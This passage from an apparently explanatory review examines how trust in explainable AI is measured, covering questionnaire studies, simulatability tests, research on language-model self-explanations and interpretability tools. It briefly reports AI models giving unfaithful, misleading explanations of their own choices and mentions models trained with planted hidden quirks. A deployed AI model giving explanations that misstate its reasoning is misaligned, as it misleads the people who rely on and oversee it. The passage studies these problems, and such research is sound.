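Sunny's experiment used a simulated loan-approval task much like the bank's. Participants worked with a good model, which was about 90% accurate, and a bad one, which was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the outcomes in its training data. Some participants saw no explanations. Others saw a list of important features, a more detailed explanation in context, or an interactive one they could query. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with the list, 3.87 with the detailed version and 4.22 with the interactive one.

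These differences are large, but there were only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation, so one enthusiastic person could change a group's average a lot. Sunny also reports averages that combine the two models, so they do not show whether explanations raised trust more in the better model. There is some sign that they did not, because participants were more accepting even of the bad model when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning.

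*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals at their normal work of scoring overnight recordings of sleeping patients for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. A model suggested where arousals began, sometimes as a black box and sometimes with plots of its confidence and of the signals that had influenced it most. At the end, the scorers rated both versions out of 10.

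| Rating | Black box | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the predictions | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Comfort | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Usefulness | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Ease of checking the predictions | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The scorers rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so with explanations they trusted the model slightly more than themselves. All five ratings in the table rose by one or two points, and enjoyment rose the most. The explanations may have improved all five things, or the scorers may have formed one favourable impression and expressed it five times. The second possibility is more plausible because they rated both versions in the same questionnaire and could see what the researchers were comparing.

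Kraft and colleagues also recorded what the scorers did, so we can check some of these opinions. One scorer wrote that evaluation went much faster with explanations. That was true for this scorer when the model helped from the start, but reviewing their own scoring with the model took them about twice as long. Across the group, sessions with explanations took roughly twice as long as those without. Another scorer, who thought the model had marked 95% of arousals correctly, accepted most of its suggestions and agreed least with the consensus of the other scorers. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust.

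The explanations themselves gave the scorers reason to be cautious, because they showed that the model relied most on breathing and pulse, whereas clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. One scorer asked for more emphasis on brain signals, but the group still gave the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility. The extra trust did have some basis. Explanations brought the scorers' results closer to the clinical labels used to train the model, by about 18% relative to the model's own performance, an improvement that the ratings could not have revealed.

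Larger studies also find that explanations raise trust scores, but usually by less. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts explaining a model's output, with and without an added text explanation from a language model. The text raised perceived trust by 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about 65% of people reported more trust and 35% less. Participants also rated their understanding higher with the text, and a statistical analysis linked this increase to the gain in trust. But because they rated their own understanding, this does not show that they understood the model better. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers gave an automated reviewer significantly higher trust scores when it attached full explanations to specific code changes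 than when it gave no explanations.

Explanations have raised trust in some studies but not in others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists eight papers in which explanations raised trust and six that could not confirm this effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes similarly mixed results for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income.

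In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases, found 1,305 records, and included 90 studies in a meta-analysis. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation. Atf and Lewis call this relationship moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they give later in the paper.

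The narrow confidence interval is for the average over all the studies, which differed a lot. About 78% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095, so about 95% of such studies would have true correlations between 0.01 and 0.38. A bank that adds explanations to its loan model might therefore see almost no change in its officers' trust or quite a noticeable one, and the average is little help in predicting which.

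I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because an average over such varied studies is hard to interpret even when it is calculated carefully. According to Atf and Lewis, 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced comparable correlations. The studies also covered very different models, explanations and ideas of trust. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and described several competing definitions of what the field measures.

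### Empty and misleading explanations

People are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even one that contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this also happens with software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group got real explanations, one got none, and one got "placebic" explanations, which looked like explanations but contained no information. A bank might give one by writing, "We refused your application because our system found it unsuitable." The paper concluded that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones, but with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

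Bad explanations do not always win people's trust, however. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. When they did not, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, despite having seen how often it was right. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked participants to judge, with help from an AI, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

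Perhaps people accept an explanation that gives them nothing to object to, but rate a system lower when its explanation looks wrong. In both Eiband's and Nourani's experiments, people's opinions depended on the explanations and not just on how well the system worked. This is a problem even when it lowers trust. Nourani's participants underrated a classifier for a reason unrelated to its accuracy, so their distrust was unwarranted under the causal definition.

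A misleading explanation can be more dangerous than an empty one because it may contain exactly what the user hopes to see. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani reported that misleading explanations could lead people to trust a bad model. Suppose the bank's model penalises certain postcodes, but its explanations list only income and late payments, which happen to vary with postcode. An officer who would have objected to the use of postcodes sees only acceptable reasons and trusts the model more. If the officer then fills in a trust questionnaire, the score will be high, and no one will be able to tell from it that the explanations were misleading.

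More recent work suggests that people still have trouble telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studied explanations designed to make people trust wrong answers. Participants reported relying on the explanation about as often when the AI's answer was wrong as when it was right. Among those who relied on it, trust stayed relatively stable when the answer was wrong. If the explanations had helped them spot wrong answers, their trust should have fallen.

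### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools for explaining models. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had altered the data to create the sort of problems data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

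On average, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One saw the jump on a chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Their average score for the tool on the Jian scale rose only slightly, from 3.70 before they used it to 3.90 afterward. A reader could not tell from these middling scores that most participants were taking the charts at face value.

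Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' real charts. The others saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features seemed the most important. Both groups found the explanations about equally reasonable. The people who saw the rearranged labels were less confident in the model itself, but just as willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on the charts meant. People with more experience of machine learning were more sceptical.

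Some of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied trusted the tools for reasons that had little to do with the charts. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This confidence in the tool's development has some basis, since other users may well have found the worst bugs, but it is no reason to believe what the tool shows about a particular model. The study found this reasoning because it let people explain themselves, and a single trust score would not have recorded it.

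### What a rating is evidence for

Comfort is the only one of the seven senses that a questionnaire measures directly. If the bank wants to know whether an officer feels at ease with the loan model, nobody is in a better position to say than the officer. The answer can still be wrong. Critics cited in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* say that such scales are unreliable and open to bias, and that people misinterpret the answer options. An officer may also say what they think the bank wants to hear. But these are ordinary measurement problems that better questionnaires can reduce.

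For the other senses of trust, a rating shows at most that someone holds a belief. If an officer strongly agrees that the scores are predictable, the bank could test that belief by asking the officer to predict some. An officer who is sure that the explanations are true may never have had a way to check. The bank needs separate evidence about the model to judge whether either belief is correct, and it must also know what caused the belief before it can call the trust warranted.

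Even the name of what a scale measures can be disputed. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reported correlations between people's trust and how they used the AI's explanations and the underlying evidence. Later the same year, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave the same figures but called the same ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust. A reader who saw only the names might think these were different findings.

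A defender of questionnaires can reply that felt trust matters whether or not it is warranted, because people who don't trust a system may not use it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) gives this link between trust and use as a reason for studying trust. In the sleep study, seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system as it was or with minor changes. If they had hated it, its accuracy might not have helped their patients. Felt trust matters less where an employer requires people to use a model, but even then an uneasy officer may look for ways to avoid using it.

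It is useful to ask people how much they trust a model, but not to aim for the highest possible score. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice but made less use of the evidence behind it (a correlation of −0.29). One participant with low trust explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If a bank's officers are uneasy about an accurate model, the bank should find out why. If the model is inaccurate, their unease may be the only thing that makes them check its scores.

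## Tests of whether people can predict what a model will do

Asking officers to predict the loan model's scores measures an ability rather than an opinion. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can predict its output. Of the seven senses of trust, this test bears most directly on predictability.

### Two kinds of prediction and one subtraction

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. For example, a loan officer might read an application and guess whether the model will refuse it. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed. The officer might learn that the model refused someone with two late payments, then guess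 whether it would have refused the same person with none. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. It is also a better check on an explanation, because if late payments are the stated reason for a refusal, removing them should make a difference.

People can often predict a model's decisions without an explanation, so a high score does not show that the explanation helped. If the model approves 85 of every 100 applications, an officer who guesses "approve" every time will be right 85% of the time. Officers can also decide what they think the right decision is and assume the model will make the same one, which works well if the model is accurate. In counterfactual tests, they can repeat the model's first answer, since a small change to an application often makes no difference. Researchers therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation, and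 call the difference the simulatability gain. If officers score 85% without explanations and 88% with them, the gain is three points.

A forward simulation test may also give away the answer if it shows participants the explanation of the new case. Anyone who reads "refused because of three late payments" can predict a refusal. Counterfactual tests avoid this by showing only the explanation of the original case.

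### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people understand and use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. For each apartment they saw eight features, such as the number of bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway.

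The models were weighted sums. One used only two of the features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The other model used the same two weights and added six more for the remaining features. The two models were about equally accurate, and the researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw it as a black box. The resulting four groups saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the model looked. A fifth group had no model.

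In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict (g), saw its prediction (m), and then estimated the real price (p). |m − g| measures how badly a participant predicted the model, and |m − p| measures how far the participant's price estimate was from the model's prediction.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output significantly better than the other groups predicted theirs, which is unsurprising because they could calculate it themselves. But people who could see all eight weights of their model made the worst predictions, worse than people with a black box.

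Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the simple, visible model stayed no closer to its predictions than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Staying closer would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model alone was more accurate than people using it, though people using it were more accurate than people without it. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. Although their estimates were no closer to the model's, people who saw the simple, visible model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

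The last two apartments tested whether people would notice large errors. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million. Both predictions were much too high because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. On the invented apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box. The result was less clear for the real apartment, where the groups departed from the model by similar amounts but those who could see the weights gave less accurate prices. People with no model gave the most accurate prices for that apartment.

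The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same, except that the difference in stated confidence disappeared.

### Why visible weights hid the errors

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before hearing about a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers used the two estimates to calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the eight-feature black box, or between the black box and the same predictions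 labeled "Human Expert". This time, however, people who could see the weights corrected the large errors about as well as everyone else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. People who see many numbers about the model may have information overload and pay less attention to the apartment. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment before the numbers appeared. The other possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had just written down their guess at the model's prediction. Those who could see the weights correctly guessed a high number. Those with a black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this mistake brought them nearer to a sensible price.

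In the fourth experiment, the 800 participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction. Half saw a red message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights again did worse at correcting the model's errors, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. This is consistent with information overload, although the message also pointed to the feature that the model handled badly. A bank could give its officers such warnings only for the kinds of unusual case it had anticipated.

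For deployed systems, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimates first, and hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Their third experiment gives some support to asking for estimates first.

These experiments cast doubt on the claim that an interpretable model lets people see when it is wrong. The participants who could best predict the model were worse than those with a black box at correcting its worst predictions. But the researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. They were looking for faults in the model, whereas participants were pricing a series of apartments. Similarly, a readable table of points may be more useful to a head of credit deciding whether to adopt the loan model than to an officer with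 forty files to get through. The experiments tested only lay people using simple sums to price apartments, so experienced loan officers might do better.

### Feeling able to predict

An officer may overestimate or underestimate their ability to predict a model. Schuff and colleagues developed their scale of perceived predictability so that researchers could compare this perception with the actual ability. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," and the score is the average. Two statements are about predictability in general, two are about whether the user has seen enough of the system, and two are about whether it behaves consistently and for reasons the user can identify.

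In the first test of the scale, 200 people rated an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The test had five versions, which varied the number and consistency of the examples people saw. Ratings differed significantly between the versions, so people can notice when a system is hard to predict, at least in that setting.

Another 200 people used a real program that judges whether a sentence about a restaurant is positive or negative. The program gives each word a score and adds the scores up, so its explanations are exactly true. It also makes mistakes that a person could learn to expect, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive because it handles "not" badly. Six groups of 25 saw the program's decisions with no explanation, with a heatmap that coloured the influential words, or with a bar chart of the same values. Half of these groups could also try out their own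 sentences. Two more groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program that added random noise to the word scores. Everyone studied 20 examples, predicted the program's decisions on new sentences, and filled in the questionnaires.

People who saw heatmaps felt that the program was more predictable than people who saw bar charts of the same information did, but the type of display had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. Random noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but they felt just as able to predict the program as before. Across all participants, the correlation between how well people felt they could predict the program and how well they did was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

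A more complex statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for the other ratings did show a link. People who felt better able to predict the program predicted it somewhat more accurately, while those who trusted it more predicted it less accurately. The heatmaps lowered trust even though they made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did. With only 25 people in a group, I would not put much weight on the exact pattern, and the explanations may have had a small effect on accuracy that the study did not detect. But a bank that used trust ratings to find out which officers understood its model could easily pick the wrong ones.

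Adding noise resembles the three-step test of warranted trust, except that Schuff and colleagues compared separate groups instead of measuring the same people twice. If the contract is that the program will behave as the user expects, noise makes the program less able to fulfill it, so people's belief should weaken. Their belief did not weaken with noise, but it did change depending on whether they saw a heatmap or a bar chart, which doesn't affect how the program behaves. By the causal definition, much of this trust was unwarranted.

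Schuff and colleagues suggest that people noticed inconsistency with shapes but not with sentences because of an illusion of explanatory depth, the common mistake of thinking that one understands how something works when one does not. People have an opinion about whether "I love the food at this place!" is positive and can mistake it for knowledge of the program, but they have no opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A. Loan officers have many opinions about who deserves a loan, so they may make the same mistake.

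### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary words when asked, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. Researchers can test whether the explanation is useful by checking if it helps an observer predict the model's other answers. This takes thousands of predictions, so researchers usually have language models act as the observer.

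Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They reason that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon resign, and explained its answers. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Each predictor saw a question, the model's answer and a second question about a similar person. It then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

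Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the second question in each pair was about a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. They used real records because earlier methods altered questions artificially, which could produce nonsense such as patients with medically inconsistent details.

The raw gain can make explanations look useless when there is little left to improve. If a predictor is already right 95% of the time, no explanation can add more than five points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

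NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.83, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.25, so the NSG is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. Out of 100 predictions, 25 were wrong before and 17 are wrong now, so the explanations have removed about a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse. However, an NSG of 0.2 can mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 or from 0.95 to 0.96, and the second could easily be due to chance, so it is best to report the raw accuracies as well.

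Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with NSGs of 11% to 37% and raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average NSG also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly. But for the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked, an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached NSGs of 78% and 91%, compared with about 35% using the explanations.

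Some explanations led predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it does this to all five predictors. In their table of ten models, this happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

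### What the gain is made of

An explanation may improve predictions only because it contains information about the subject. For example, an explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease could help someone predict almost any competent model. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations produced an NSG of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. Own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

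Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That may be right, but the advantage is small. In every family, the substitutes achieved about nine tenths of the gain without any access to the model they were explaining. Perhaps the models share many criteria, in which case an explanation from one could be true of another. Even so, someone deciding whether to believe an explanation should pay more attention to the few points of advantage than to the full 36%.

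Hong and Roth found a similar mixture with step-by-step reasoning, which a model writes before its answer. They had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three fairly small models, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. When GPT-5-mini read a Llama model's reasoning, it correctly predicted that model's answers to other questions 24 percentage points more often. When it used the same reasoning to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was 18 points.

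They also compared several types of explanation on the same questions, including some from an attribution method that alters the passage to find which parts most influence the answer.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
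| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewording improved people's predictions much less than a clumsy template that quoted the sentence, so the explanation that reads best may not be the one that helps people predict the model.

### Tools that look inside the model

Self-explanations are easy to get but need not be true, so some researchers prefer to inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate activations into words. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Natural-language autoencoders write a description of an activation. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into features, each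 with a short label.

To test the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, the researchers ran models on real user conversations and had an AI agent look for surprising responses, then edit the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, a Gemma model was explaining a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers that the function would return. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

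Such experiments produce claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could consult one of the tools up to five times.

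None of the three tools helped the predictor make better predictions. This held for both main models the researchers studied, for predictors from three companies, and after considerable effort to find better ways of using the tools. The predictor did take the tools' output into account. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association that the model had memorised, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel out the benefit.

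Karvonen and colleagues offer a reason why a model's own account of itself helps an observer when a direct look at its activations does not. Descriptions from the activation-reading tools usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. Among claims whose edits did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A self-explanation normally gives a reason for the behaviour, and even a roughly correct reason gives the observer a rule to apply to the next case.

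The two studies also set their predictors different tasks. Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only a bare answer before they read the explanation, so the explanation could add a lot of information. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor was a stronger model and saw the whole conversation from the start. Its cases were also harder, because the agent had picked out surprising behaviour and the false claims had seemed promising enough for it to test. I suspect all these differences contributed, but no experiment has yet tested self-explanations and activation tools on the same task with the same predictor.

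The tools have done better in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted quirk is easy to spot because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read. A good record at finding planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that the tools can explain ordinary behaviour, although Karvonen and colleagues' result does not show that the tools are worthless.

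Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. But a small model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. This is some evidence against the special self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, although answering yes or no about edits, as these models were trained to do, is quite different from explaining an answer in one's own words.

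### People gain less than machines

A bank that shows explanations to its officers needs to know whether those explanations help people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of general-knowledge questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible improvement (the NSG), and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

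An explanation that makes officers much more confident but hardly more accurate may leave the bank worse off, because confident officers are less likely to check. Just seeing each question again might have made the volunteers somewhat more confident, but probably not by more than a full point. The study is also too small to show whether the gain in accuracy was real.

The volunteers' written reasons help to show when explanations are useful. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They gained nothing when the new question was almost the same as the old one, because they could already guess the answer. They also gained nothing when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous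 jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from this what GPT-4 would conclude about police officers.

Machine predictors gained far more. Averaged over the different explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one. The stronger model gained less mainly because it was better at predicting without help. Some of the increase may have come from the models guessing more often. The paper reports how often they made a guess, and on one type of yes-or-no question the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations. That is worse than a coin toss, which suggests that not guessing counted as an error.

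Hong and Roth also tested whether machine predictors could replace people. On the questions that people had answered, the machine made the same prediction about 60% of the time. The answers were all yes or no, so random guesses would match about 50% of the time. The large gains that machine predictors show in this and other studies therefore may not apply to loan officers.

### Predictors that ignore the explanation

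Another weakness of machine predictors, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), is that they can often do the model's task themselves and ignore the explanation. Suppose the model sorts short biographies by profession. A language model that reads about someone's work in a dental clinic will predict "dentist", and this will usually match the model's output, whatever the explanation was.

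Poché and colleagues tested this with four language models as predictors. In each test, the model being predicted had answered half of the cases correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. They must therefore have shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations slightly improved three of the four predictors. On film reviews, predictions matched the true answer almost every time, whatever information the predictors had.

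The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method described the model's concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". Predictors averaged 71.2% with either method on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

One fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, from which the predictor could learn that Class 1 meant "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method they tried. A high score with hidden names may therefore show only that the explanation revealed the names.

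They recommend several changes to the tests:

- Include more cases in which the model is wrong, since knowledge of the task is less help there.
- Include an empty explanation that gives away the labels as a baseline, to check that the ranking rewards meaningful explanations.
- Use several predictors, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test enough times to get stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
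- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor cannot easily do by itself.

Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. The objection also does not invalidate the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. A predictor that ignores explanations will be about as accurate with them as without them, so the measured gain tends to understate the value of good explanations. Gains that come from information about the task, as with the substitute explanations, make explanations look more revealing than they are. Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation corrects neither error, so a careful study also needs a comparison with explanations from another source.

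### Predictable and wrong

The last experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment of 350 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who has the model's two weights can correctly calculate that it will value the apartment at $1,140,000, even though that valuation is badly wrong.

An officer who can predict the loan model's scores may be no better at telling which ones are mistaken. To recognise a mistake, the officer needs the knowledge of the model used to predict scores and must also know something about the applicant that the model omits or handles wrongly. The bank would have to test this ability separately, by giving officers a mixture of correct and mistaken scores and asking which they would overrule.

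Good predictions also do not prove that an explanation is true. Suppose the loan model relies on postcodes but its explanations cite late payments, which are more common in the penalised postcodes. An officer who believes the explanations will still predict most refusals correctly. The test will reveal the mistake only if it includes people with late payments in favoured postcodes, or people without late payments in penalised ones. The choice of test cases therefore determines which false explanations the test can catch. This is one reason other researchers plant a known influence in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it.

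Test results are also averages over a chosen set of cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. An explanation that helps officers with most applicants could still mislead them about a small group. Success on this year's applications also doesn't show that officers could predict the model's scores in a recession, when they would meet combinations of income and debt that they had never seen it score.

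## Experiments on when people follow a model's advice

An officer who can predict the loan model's scores still has to decide whether to act on them. Researchers cannot directly observe readiness to act, so they give participants advice from a model and record whether the participants follow it.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the model's advice with or without an explanation, and answers again. This design comes from older research on how people use advice from other people, and the third apartment-price experiment also used it.

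The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's advice. It also counts people who would have made the same decision without the advice, and so did not rely on the model. Researchers can exclude these cases by recording each person's answer before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people adopt the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

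Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also consider who was right. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the person either follows the model's advice or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person switches to the model's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong at first | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance |
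| Model wrong, person right at first | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Many other researchers use "over-reliance" more loosely, for any agreement with a wrong answer, even when the person would have made the same mistake alone. "Appropriate reliance" usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring the person and the model together to do better than either does alone.

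The experiment tested 200 people on hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by paid fakers. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. For some participants, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. Without highlights, people who started out wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time, and people who started out right resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. With highlights, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Only the increase in switching to correct advice was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.05).

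Without highlights, people accepted 29.6% of correct advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% of wrong advice these people resisted as a sign that they could recognise it, but the similar acceptance rates don't support that. With highlights, people accepted 38.9% of correct advice and 30.6% of wrong advice, so the explanations may have helped them a little in telling the two apart. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people working alone, so neither met the higher bar. Average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

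### Which cases the model gets wrong

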